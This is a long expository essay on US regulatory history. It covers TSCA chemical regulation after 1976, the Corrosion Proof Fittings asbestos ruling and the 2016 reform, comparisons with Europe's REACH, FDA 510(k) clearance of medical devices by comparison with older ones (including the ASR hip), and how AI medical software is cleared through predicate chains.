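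In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on the roughly 2,800 organic chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest amounts. It found no basic toxicity tests for 43 percent of them, and a full set for only 7 percent. The agency then asked companies to volunteer the missing data instead of requiring it by rule. So nobody can measure the delay in regulation for most existing chemicals, as with undisclosed food ingredients.

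### *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*

Asbestos was different because scientists had studied it thoroughly. By 1976 they knew that it caused lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In July 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule that banned nearly all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if lives saved later were given less weight. The ban would cost $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $5 million for each life saved.

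Asbestos companies sued, and in 1991 three judges of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, set aside most of the rule. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected to how the EPA had justified a ban.

The Act told the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately, from a list that ran from a warning label to a complete ban. The EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing more and had largely skipped the options in between. The judges wanted it to start with the mildest measure, work out the costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only if the risk remained unreasonable. They also wanted this reasoning for individual products. The overall average had obscured the cost of banning asbestos pipe, which by the EPA's own figures would save three lives for $128 million to $227 million,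 or about $43 million to $76 million a life.

The EPA also had to evaluate the toxicity of the products that would replace asbestos. This was reasonable in principle, since a ban can do harm if the substitute is worse. But a rule covering 25 products, with five possible measures for each, would need 125 comparisons of cost and benefit before the EPA evaluated any substitutes. Bergeson and Engler report that many people thought the EPA could never meet the standard, and that the ruling effectively ended its efforts to ban existing chemicals.

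The Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2021) lists the few restrictions that the EPA had placed on chemicals from before 1976. Six of the eight entries predate the 2016 reform:

- chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol sprays
- nitrosamines in metalworking fluids
- hexavalent chromium in some cooling towers
- some asbestos paper products, and any new use of asbestos
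- wastes contaminated with dioxin
- polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial oils that Congress had singled out in the Act itself

The 1991 ruling cannot fully explain why this list is short, because the EPA had restricted only a handful of chemicals in the 15 years before it. According to Bergeson and Engler, staff were busy in those years setting up the Inventory and the review of new chemicals.

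The ban's failure also mattered less for asbestos than it might have. American consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes by 2020, largely because manufacturers feared injury lawsuits, which TSCA did not preempt. Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the Fifth Circuit had itself opened the modern era of those lawsuits with a 1973 decision. The threat of lawsuits offered much less protection where no injured worker could trace an illness to a product, as is usually the case with a little-studied solvent.

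### "Covered", not approved

Bergeson and Engler argue that neither Congress nor the EPA ever vouched for the 62,000 chemicals. They say grandfathering meant only that the Act "covered" these chemicals, which the EPA had not reviewed as a condition of sale. They blame a "misperception that grandfathering was the same as approval" for letting manufacturing processes and complicated supply chains grow up around the chemicals. Both work at Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm whose clients include chemical companies.

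They are right about the law, and the warning on the EPA's web page suggests that people really were confused. A misreading can make policy hard to change, because people act on what they believe. A factory owner who wrongly thinks the government has checked a solvent will invest as much as one whose solvent passed a review, and both plants will later cost the same to convert. A misreading may even last longer than a real finding, since the agency has no approval to withdraw.

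Mistaking a listing on the Inventory for EPA approval had no legal force. The companies won the asbestos case because of the words "least burdensome", which would have protected them just as well if everybody had understood the Inventory. Bergeson and Engler give no evidence of who held the mistaken belief. Large chemical companies had lawyers who knew what the Inventory was, and they needed to know only that the sale was legal. The mistake more plausibly influenced their customers and the public, who might otherwise have pressed for tests. It probably added to the delay, but much less than the burden of proof did.

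### What Congress changed in 2016

By the 2010s chemical companies wanted a new law too, because they preferred a single national system to separate state rules. California and Washington had passed their own chemical laws in 2008, and other states were adding restrictions. The Lautenberg Act, which passed with support from both parties in June 2016, removed the "least burdensome" requirement. It also barred the EPA from considering cost when judging whether a risk is unreasonable, though the agency must still consider cost when it chooses a restriction. The act required the EPA to work through existing chemicals in order of priority, with deadlines.

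In return, companies got stronger preemption of state rules. If the EPA evaluates an existing chemical and officially finds no unreasonable risk, states generally cannot restrict it for the uses the EPA considered, although the Act protects many older state rules and allows waivers. The 1976 listing had not limited states in this way.

The reform loosened the circular rule on testing without removing it. The EPA can now order a company to run tests without first writing a rule, but it must still justify the order with substantial evidence. A federal appeals court threw out one order in July 2024 because the EPA had relied partly on records it had not made public (JD Supra, *Court Vacates TSCA Section 4 Test Order*). The agency has issued no test orders since October 2024, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

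Congress made a larger change to the review of new chemicals. The EPA's silence used to be enough for production to begin, but officials must now make one of these determinations and publish their reasons:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk.
- Officials lack the information to judge it, or it may present an unreasonable risk, or people and the environment will be exposed to a lot of it.
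- It is not likely to present an unreasonable risk.

Only the last determination lets a company proceed without restrictions. Missing information used to work in the company's favour, but now it gives the EPA grounds to impose conditions or ask for tests.

| | Before 2016 | After 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions on new chemicals per year | Over 700 | About 185 |
| Share of new chemicals that the EPA restricted | About 24 percent | 85 percent |

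Bergeson and Engler, who give these figures, add that reviews now take more than 500 days on average, although the legal limit is 90 days, which the EPA can extend to 180. They think the agency restricts almost everything it cannot call low hazard, however good the data. Beveridge & Diamond report that the EPA found only 13 new substances or uses "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk in the first half of 2026, and that it had a backlog of 571 submissions on 1 June.

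Staff shortages and policy changes between administrations must account for some of that delay. Whatever the causes, the affirmative finding has been hard to get, unlike the early reassurance about leaded petrol.

### Judging a chemical by its relatives

Even after 2016, a company need not test a new chemical before sending in its notice. If the notice includes no test results, EPA staff look for tested chemicals with a similar structure, called analogues, and assume that the new one will behave the same way. They also use statistical models. For many simple solvents, for example, toxicity to fish rises steadily with how readily the chemical dissolves in fat, so staff can fit a line through the tested solvents and use it to estimate the toxicity of an untested one.

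To assess risks to human health, EPA reviewers usually compare a harmless dose with the expected exposure. Suppose rats that ate a chemically similar substance showed no ill effects at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and reviewers expect factory workers to absorb 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day of the chemical under review. The harmless dose is 250 times the exposure. Reviewers typically want a margin of at least 100, which allows a factor of ten for differences between rats and people and another ten for differences among people. The EPA could reasonably find that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk.

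But if the new chemical were five times as toxic as its analogue, the true margin would be 50 and the finding would be wrong. Nobody could discover this from the file, because it would contain no measurement of the new chemical's toxicity.

This method is quick, needs no new animal tests, and lets the EPA restrict a suspicious chemical before anyone has been hurt. It works better for members of a well-studied chemical family than for unfamiliar structures. The exposure estimate depends heavily on what the company tells the EPA about how it will make and use the chemical.

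The resulting evidence is partly the developer's and partly independent. Outsiders can run several of the EPA's models, but they often cannot see the company's full notice. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, had to sue for unredacted notices, and a chemical company, Arkema, then sued to block the release of its own. Under the 2016 Act, confidentiality claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them with a justification, and the first began to expire in June 2026.

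### Evaluations, rules and bills in late 2026

By the end of June 2026 the EPA had finished evaluating 22 existing chemicals, according to Beveridge & Diamond's list, counting asbestos once. Bergeson and Engler's count of 15 leaves out seven finished from December 2025 onwards. A court order requires the agency to finish ten more by 31 December. The 22 chemicals are about one in 2,800 of those on the original Inventory, many of which are no longer in use. The EPA once estimated that about 15,000 were in commerce, and the 22 would be about one in 700 of those.

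An evaluation does not restrict anything until the EPA follows it with a rule. The agency has issued five final rules under the new process, all in 2024, and all five went to court.

| Chemical | State of the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Chrysotile asbestos, the only type still imported | The ban stands. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all challenges in November 2026 |
| Methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers | The Fifth Circuit struck down the rule and the finding of risk in September 2026 |
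| Trichloroethylene, a degreaser | In June 2026 a case was under way in the Third Circuit, and the EPA wanted to reconsider the rule's exemptions |
| Perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent | In June 2026 the court case was on hold while the EPA prepared amendments |
| Carbon tetrachloride, used to make other chemicals | In June 2026 the court case was on hold while the EPA prepared amendments |

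The asbestos ruling came from the same court that had rejected the 1989 ban 35 years earlier. Gelman calls the 2024 rule the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive a challenge on appeal. But its survival does little to show whether the EPA has met the legal standard, because the judges never considered the evidence on asbestos. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) dismissed the challenges because neither the industry groups, who thought the ban too strict, nor the unions and health groups, who thought it too weak, had properly shown that the rule harmed their members.

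In the methylene chloride case, another panel of the same court did look at the evidence. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found the EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence, and held that the agency cannot play down information in its files without a strong justification. The "least burdensome" requirement is gone, but the EPA still has to defend a finding of harm in detail, while no one has to defend the safety of a chemical that it has never evaluated.

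Judges sometimes rule against the EPA for regulating too little. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the agency had not justified leaving some uses of the flame retardant decaBDE unregulated. The ruling relied on a special part of the Act that tells the EPA to restrict chemicals that persist and build up in living things.

The EPA's own safety findings have not lasted long either. In 2020 and 2021 the agency judged chemicals one use at a time and cleared some uses. In 2022, under a new president, it replaced these with single findings for whole chemicals, including Pigment Violet 29. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), the EPA's latest proposal would drop the whole-chemical approach and let the agency leave out some uses and exposures. Companies and state governments can't base plans on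 findings that change with each administration, which is a different problem from lock-in.

Congress set a ten-year limit on the fees that companies pay towards the EPA's reviews, so it had to revisit the Act in 2026. House and Senate committees also drafted wider amendments, mostly to speed up the review of new chemicals. The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026) reports that the Senate draft would replace the words "will not present any unreasonable risk" with "is not likely to present" such a risk. The ordinary review already uses the weaker phrase, but the tests for exemptions from that review use the stricter one, so the change would make it easier to skip the review.

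Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached and extended the fees only to 11 December 2026, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress may renew the fees but is unlikely to change much else. Democrats, who showed little enthusiasm for either draft, take control of Congress in January.

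### Europe puts the duty on the company

In 1981 Europe began requiring companies to test new chemicals before selling them, but it too exempted those already on the market, about 100,000 in all. Twenty years later the exempt chemicals still made up more than 99 percent of the volume on sale, and the authorities had picked only 141 of them for priority review.

European officials also made slow progress, although no European court had issued a ruling like the Fifth Circuit's in 1991. This is good evidence that the ruling was not the main cause of the American delay. Both systems exempted chemicals already on sale and then left officials to build a case against each one.

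The European Union reversed that burden with its regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH), which took effect in June 2007. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data, with more required at higher volumes. At ten tonnes or more, the company must also write a chemical safety report. The rule applies to both old and new chemicals, although the EU phased in the old ones over eleven years, starting with the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous.

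Companies had registered 21,551 substances by the last deadline, in May 2018, according to the European Chemicals Agency, which runs the system. No American programme has collected data on a similar scale. Turkey, South Korea, China and Britain now have versions of the law. Bergeson and Engler, who are critical of how much testing REACH demands at the outset, report that companies now often prefer to launch new chemicals in Europe. They call this paradoxical, but companies may simply find it easier to budget for a fixed list of tests than for an American review of unknown length.

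REACH has done less to ensure data quality. German authorities reported in 2018 that about a third of the files they examined on the highest-volume chemicals failed at least one legal requirement, and the EU later raised the minimum share of files that its chemicals agency must check from 5 to 20 percent. Almost all of the data come from the companies themselves, which choose the studies and usually submit summaries, so outsiders often can't check the full results.

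Restrictions have also come slowly. By 2022 the EU had put only 59 entries on its list of substances that companies need special permission to use. The agency mainly checks that a file is complete before it issues a registration number, so registration does not mean that anyone has approved the chemical. A customer who sees the number could easily make the same mistake that Bergeson and Engler describe in the United States.

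## 1976 to 2026: medical devices cleared by comparison with older ones

The Medical Device Amendments, which Congress passed in May 1976, let existing products stay on sale, much as that year's chemicals law did. They also let a company sell a new device without proving it safe if the device was "substantially equivalent" to something already on the market. Congress meant this as a minor, temporary route while FDA sorted devices by risk and wrote standards for them, but FDA took 14 years to do the sorting and wrote few standards. In fiscal year 2013, FDA let 2,895 devices onto the market by comparison and approved 44 on their own evidence, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014).

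### Clearance and approval

The FDA puts devices in three classes. Class I holds simple products such as toothbrushes, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as infusion pumps, and class III covers high-risk ones such as artificial heart valves. Class III devices normally need premarket approval. Most class II devices need only clearance, which is based on comparison with an older device that regulators call the predicate. This clearance is usually called 510(k), after a section of the law.

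| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What FDA decides | Whether the device is substantially equivalent to its predicate | Whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Usual evidence | A comparison and laboratory tests, sometimes with clinical data | Clinical data, normally from trials |
| FDA staff time, as the Supreme Court gave it in 1996 | About 20 hours | About 1,200 hours |
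| FDA's standard fee in fiscal year 2025 | $24,335 | $540,783 |

Since 1990 the law has required a substantially equivalent device to have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also use the same technology, or different technology that is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety. FDA may demand clinical data to determine equivalence. The test therefore depends on the predicate's safety, which FDA may never have examined.

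### How a chain of predicates forms

Suppose that a company was selling a steel bone screw before the law took effect on 28 May 1976.

1. FDA puts bone screws in class II. The steel screw stays on sale, and its maker never has to test it in patients.
2. In 1982 a second company shows in the laboratory that its titanium screw is as strong as the steel one, and FDA clears it.
3. In 1992 a third company adds a coating and cites the titanium screw as its predicate. It doesn't have to mention the steel one.
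4. In 2005 a fourth company cites the coated screw for its coating and another firm's screw for its hollow shaft. Nobody has ever sold a screw with both features.
5. The first company drops its steel screw because too many work loose. The later screws stay on sale, and a newcomer may still cite any of them, including the steel one.

FDA could answer every question correctly along this chain without anybody measuring how often the screws fail in patients.

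The 1976 law did not clearly allow step 3, but FDA let companies cite recently cleared devices. By 1989 the agency feared that a court would stop the practice and force many new devices into full approval, so it asked Congress to endorse its reading of the law. Congress did so in 1990, as the Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) recounts. The agency's informal practice became law partly because too many products already depended on it, which is close to Arthur's increasing returns.

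Congress also made it hard to disqualify predicates. A device stays eligible unless FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. FDA has rarely used those powers, and if a company quietly withdraws a bad product, the product can still serve as a predicate. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that his staff were legally required to accept such predicates. In 2010 FDA estimated that 29 percent of cleared devices had never gone on sale or had since disappeared from the market, and it did not know why.

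*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* links 183 later devices, or descendants, to Mersilene Mesh, a product from before 1976. The researchers found no public clinical data for any of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants, and FDA's database lacked the required summary for six of them. FDA may have seen unpublished data, but outsiders had no clinical data to check.

Kessler and Phillips (2010) argue in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* that critics overstate the role of 1976, because companies now usually cite recent devices and the comparison moves forward with the technology. That is fair for the typical device, but the law does not require a company to cite the best device available, so an inferior product can still be cleared if its maker finds an equally poor predicate.

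### The ASR hip

Most artificial hips have a metal ball that moves in a plastic-lined socket. The plastic wears, which is a problem for younger and more active patients. In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers therefore returned to an older idea, a metal ball in a metal socket. They thought modern machining would fix the faults of the early versions. More than 500,000 Americans received metal-on-metal hips, according to *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012).

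Metal-on-metal hips were class III devices, but older types in that class could use the 510(k) route until FDA either required full approval or moved them to a lower class. In 1990, Congress told the agency to finish making those decisions. As of December 2012, it had not done so for 19 types.

DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, used this route for a hip called the ASR XL. Its April 2008 application to FDA described the change as a simple addition of larger cup sizes to devices already cleared, and FDA agreed 86 days later. The file contained no clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA's records to trace the hip's predicates back more than five decades. It counts 95 devices, including 52 sockets and 15 balls and sleeves.

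The chain ended at three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons and manufacturers had abandoned all three long before 2008 because patients needed revision (surgery to replace the implant) far more often than with other hips. DePuy had also compared the ASR XL with older devices one feature at a time. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that its surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them.

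Independent evidence came from national registries in Australia and Britain, which record nearly every hip operation and any later revision. Australia's registry had reported high revision rates for the ASR by 2007, according to the timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*. That first warning concerned the resurfacing version, which caps the patient's own hip bone instead of replacing it. In September 2008, two months after FDA's decision, the registry reported the same problem with the ASR XL.

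| Device | Revised within five years | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASR XL, England and Wales | About 13 percent | More than four times the rate for all hip replacements together |
| ASR resurfacing, Australia | 10.9 percent | 4 percent for other resurfacing hips |

The Australian figures come from *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*. DePuy withdrew the ASR hips in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled them worldwide in 2010.

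A short trial before sale might have missed the ASR XL's high failure rate, but a registry with thousands of patients could find it quickly. If surgeons had given 300 patients the ASR XL and 300 a standard hip, the British rates imply roughly 39 revisions against 9 after five years, far too big a gap to be chance. But if failures had come at a steady pace, there would have been about 8 against 2 after one year, too few to be sure of a difference. Ardaugh and his colleagues say the excess was visible in the Australian registry from nine months.

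FDA decided that the resurfacing version had no suitable predicate and made DePuy seek full approval. In August 2009 the agency told the company that its evidence of safety and effectiveness was inadequate, and it never approved the device. The two DePuy products had the same bearing and FDA reviewed them within a few years of each other, but it cleared only the XL, which had a predicate. The comparison is unusually direct but not perfect, because the agency had another year of registry reports by August 2009, and the XL had a stem and a metal sleeve that the resurfacing version lacked.

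Yet the predicate system was not solely to blame. European regulators require each device to meet general safety principles on its own, without a predicate, but surgeons in Britain were implanting the ASR hip from 2003, five years before the American decision. European rules at the time let such implants onto the market on the basis of laboratory work and published literature. Britain and Australia allowed the same faulty hip, but discovered the problem sooner because they had national registries tracking hip implants, which the United States lacked.

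FDA required full approval for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016, 26 years after Congress told it to decide and about eight years after the Australian warning. No company has since won approval for one. Surgeons had largely stopped using them by 2016, so the rule's lateness probably injured few people. Most of the harm came earlier, from a clearance FDA gave after a registry had reported trouble with the same bearing.

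### What the Institute of Medicine concluded, and Shapiro's reply

FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, to review the 510(k) process. The institute's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that Congress had designed the process only to establish that a device was equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance therefore could not show that a device was safe and effective, although FDA had described the purpose of the process as giving consumers safe and effective devices. The report also found that FDA's data systems were too poor for the agency to trace the decisions on which each clearance rested.

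The committee wanted Congress and FDA to replace the process for class II devices with one that combined review before sale and monitoring afterwards. It complained that nobody had the information to tell whether cleared devices were generally dangerous, but it did not claim that they were. FDA kept the process.

Shapiro, a lawyer at an FDA law firm, thinks the committee got the history backwards. He argues that the 1976 scheme was unworkable because Congress expected one agency to write performance standards for hundreds of types of device. In his view, FDA officials rescued it by turning a temporary provision into a working system, and Congress knowingly ratified the result in 1990. Since then, a cleared device has had to be at least as safe and effective as its predicate, and FDA can demand clinical data when a comparison is not enough.

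He also says that the comparison suits moderate-risk products, where a reviewer can concentrate on what has changed, and that requiring full approval for every new thermometer would waste effort. He regards metal-on-metal hips as a leftover from the transition that has no bearing on how well the process works for class I and class II devices.

The recall figures support him more than most critics acknowledge. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes a study of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, in which 80 of the devices, or 71 percent, had come through 510(k). But about 98 percent of reviewed devices use this route. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed 28,556 devices and found that approved devices had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of cleared devices, and 7.3 times the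 hazard of a high-risk recall. Approved devices are riskier by nature, so this does not prove that clearance is the better test, but it does mean that the raw share of recalls is weak evidence against 510(k).

In the same systematic review, 13 of the 80 cleared devices with serious recalls, or 16 percent, were class III. Class III devices made up less than 2 percent of clearances between 1996 and 2009. The periods do not match exactly, but the gap is large. Serious recalls seem to have been concentrated among high-risk products that Congress had always intended for full approval, which supports Shapiro on class II. The idea that clearing these products by comparison was only a transition is harder to defend, because it lasted about 40 years.

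### Predicates with a record of recalls

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), writing in JAMA, tested whether devices with serious recalls tended to have been cleared by comparison with older devices, called predicates, that also had serious recalls. They took 156 cleared devices that had been the subject of FDA's most serious grade of recall between 2017 and 2021, and could identify predicates for 127. Of those, 56 (44 percent) had cited a device with a serious recall of its own. The recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely to have a recalled predicate as a matched group of devices without such recalls.

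Of the recalled devices, 104 had themselves served as predicates for 265 later products. Half of the 104 had at least one descendant with a serious recall.

The researchers started from devices that had already failed and worked backwards, so 44 percent is not the share of devices with recalled predicates that will fail. The association could also come partly from the type of product. Makers of infusion pumps and ventilators recall them often, and a new pump will naturally cite an old one. Matching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Still, a 6.4-fold difference is large, and screening out recalled predicates looks easy, since FDA already holds the recall records. In 2023 the agency issued draft guidance advising companies to avoid predicates with unresolved design problems or design-related recalls. Companies can ignore this advice, and only Congress can change which predicates the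 law allows.

FDA has sometimes stopped sales of a whole type of device that it had earlier cleared. In 2002 it cleared the first mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina because it considered the product similar to existing surgical mesh. After reports of pain and of mesh wearing through tissue accumulated, the agency warned in 2011 that serious complications were not rare. It moved the product to class III in 2016. In 2019, 17 years after the first clearance, it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling the mesh because they had failed to show that it was safe and effective enough.

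### Lawsuits: *Lohr* and *Riegel*

A device's route to market also determines whether an injured patient can sue. The 1976 law bars states from setting requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury verdict that a manufacturer should have used a safer design arguably creates such a requirement.

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when the lead of her Medtronic pacemaker, the wire that carries current to the heart, failed. FDA had cleared the lead under 510(k). In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue, reasoning that the process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". FDA had allowed Medtronic to sell the lead because it resembled an older product, but had not required any particular design.

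*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, after which a manufacturer needs permission for changes that affect safety. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that approval imposes federal requirements specific to the device, and that ordinary negligence and product liability claims are barred because they would add to those requirements. Patients can still sue if the company broke FDA's requirements, but that is much harder to prove.

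Two settlements show roughly how much this distinction can affect compensation. Johnson & Johnson agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to some 8,000 Americans who had needed surgery to replace an ASR hip. Medtronic recalled its Sprint Fidelis defibrillator leads in 2007 after some fractured. The leads had premarket approval, and after *Riegel* federal judges dismissed most of the claims. Medtronic settled in 2010 for $268 million, also with about 8,000 claimants. The injuries were different, so the whole gap can't be attributed to preemption, but a nearly tenfold difference in the average payment is hard to explain without it.

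Lawsuits also produce evidence. The ASR litigation brought out an estimate that no regulator had published, an internal DePuy projection from 2011 that nearly 40 percent of the hips would fail within five years.

The two rulings are consistent with each other, since both tie patients' ability to sue to the strength of the official finding. Clearance rests on poorer evidence than approval and so constrains later lawsuits less, while approval largely blocks them. The weakness of this arrangement is that, by Dubin's figures, approved devices are more prone to high-risk recalls, and their patients have the least chance of forcing a company to disclose its documents.

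### How AI software enters the chain

Most medical AI reaches American hospitals by the same route, clearance by comparison with an older device, called a predicate. A product with no predicate can go through de novo classification. FDA reviews the first device of the type, puts the type in class I or class II, and may set conditions, called special controls, that every later device of that type must also meet. The first device can then serve as a predicate for later ones.

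Viz.ai's ContaCT, which FDA authorised in February 2018, looks for signs of a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. The main accuracy test compared the software with two neuroradiologists on 300 existing scans. In August 2018 the agency cleared Aidoc's BriefCase, which flagged bleeding in the brain, with ContaCT as its predicate. A blockage and a bleed look different on a scan and need nearly opposite treatment, but FDA accepted that both products had the same intended use, moving urgent scans up the queue. Aidoc had to show that its software found bleeds accurately, but not that patients did better when a hospital used it.

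FDA is still adding device types to class II. On 30 November 2026 it published orders for two kinds of software, one that reads images from a swallowed capsule camera and one that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a treatment that destroys it. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), both decisions had taken effect in December 2023, nearly three years before FDA published the orders. The special controls for the capsule software address risks including false positives and algorithm failures.

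This is a better start than the hips had, since FDA examined the first device and wrote down what its successors must prove. But not every chain starts that way. In The Lancet Digital Health, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of cleared AI devices and found that more than a third descended directly from products without AI. Those comparisons raise the problem in step 4 of the bone screw example, because nobody can learn how often a neural network will miss a tumour by comparing it with a conventional image viewer.

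### How many AI devices, and on what evidence

FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software company. The list is incomplete because the agency builds it by searching its own summaries for AI-related terms. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) notes that most of the devices came through 510(k). About three-quarters of the listed devices are for radiology. Two-thirds of the 740 manufacturers have only one authorised product, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

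How many of these devices have published clinical evidence depends heavily on what one counts. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in Nature Medicine, looked for any published clinical validation, including tests on old patient records, and found none for 43 percent of 521 devices. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, set a higher bar and searched for registered trials that followed patients forwards in time:

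| Evidence found for 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025 | Devices | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5 percent |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9 percent |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9 percent |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital | 3 | 0.2 percent |

Only 0.3 percent of radiology tools had registered trials, a co-author told the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

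The figure of three should be interpreted carefully. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber doesn't need a trial with deaths as the endpoint, because old scans with known answers can test whether it measures correctly. Searches that match product names with trial registers will also miss some studies. The shortage of trials matters more for software sold on the promise of changing care, such as a tool that is supposed to get stroke patients treated sooner.

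Trials of that kind are feasible. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. With AI support, radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test for past choices, the lack of such trials for most triage software looks like an error, since a better option was available. But no single company had much reason to pay for a trial, because FDA did not ask for one and competitors could cite the cleared product anyway.

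Recalls give a rough early check on authorised devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025, JAMA Health Forum) found that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43 percent of those recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation accounted for a disproportionate share. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause.

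A recall rate of 6 percent is not unusual. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 6.2 percent of 3,194 cleared plastic surgery products had been recalled. The AI devices had mostly been on sale for a shorter time, so the comparison probably favors them. A software recall may also require only an update that takes a few minutes to install. I would put more weight on the timing, since a modest trial before sale could have found the kind of faults that show up within a year.

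Under *Lohr*, patients can generally sue over a cleared AI device. Manufacturers may argue that special controls are specific enough to block some claims, a position one federal appeals court accepted for tampon warning labels in 1997. The greater obstacle is probably practical, because a patient may never learn that software was involved if it fails to flag a scan and the radiologist also misses the bleed.

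### FDA policy in 2025 and 2026

FDA has been reducing what it checks before sale and trying to learn more afterwards. It is further along with the first.

AI developers often retrain their products, and a significant change ordinarily requires a new submission to the FDA. FDA guidance, finished in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, lets a company describe planned changes in advance, along with how it will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. This is sensible for small improvements, and it leaves a written record. Under the old system, manufacturers largely decided for themselves when small modifications had added up to something new, often without leaving such a record.

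FDA has also narrowed the range of products it reviews. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on software that advises clinicians, so that more of this software can be sold without review. In June it announced plans to drop the 510(k) requirement for more types of device that it had never classified, according to RAPS's *FDA to exempt five more unclassified devices from premarket notification*. FDA's log, *CDRH New* (2026), lists a notice published on 16 September on exempting radiology software that detects, diagnoses or triages.

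That last category includes the products whose clearances trace back to ContaCT. Under an exemption, a new triage product could go on sale without FDA comparing it with an older device, although the special controls would still apply. A 1997 law permits exemptions where review is unnecessary to assure safety. The argument for an exemption here is that FDA has seen a great many of these products and learns little from each additional file. The argument against is that its experience consists mainly of comparisons and tests on old scans, in the specialty with the fewest registered trials. If FDA takes its many clearances as proof that the products are safe in use, it will be treating equivalence as a safety finding, which the Institute of Medicine warned against.

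Efforts to collect evidence after sale are at an earlier stage. In January 2025 FDA issued draft guidance asking AI developers to describe their training and test data, report performance for different groups of patients and plan for monitoring. That September it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its TEMPO pilot lets selected digital health companies offer products before the usual authorisation while they collect data on patients, and the agency was choosing participants in July and August 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October.

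Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests, fits the predicate system worst. A device must share an intended use with its predicate, and a system that can answer almost any medical question has no obvious single use. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices on 18 August and asked for comments on risk assessment, review before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper proposes what RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls a competency-based approach. Whatever FDA chooses, the first generative device it authorises through de novo classification will become the predicate for the next, so the evidence FDA demands for that device will matter far more than usual.

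## 2000 to 2026: a company-written safety review of glyphosate

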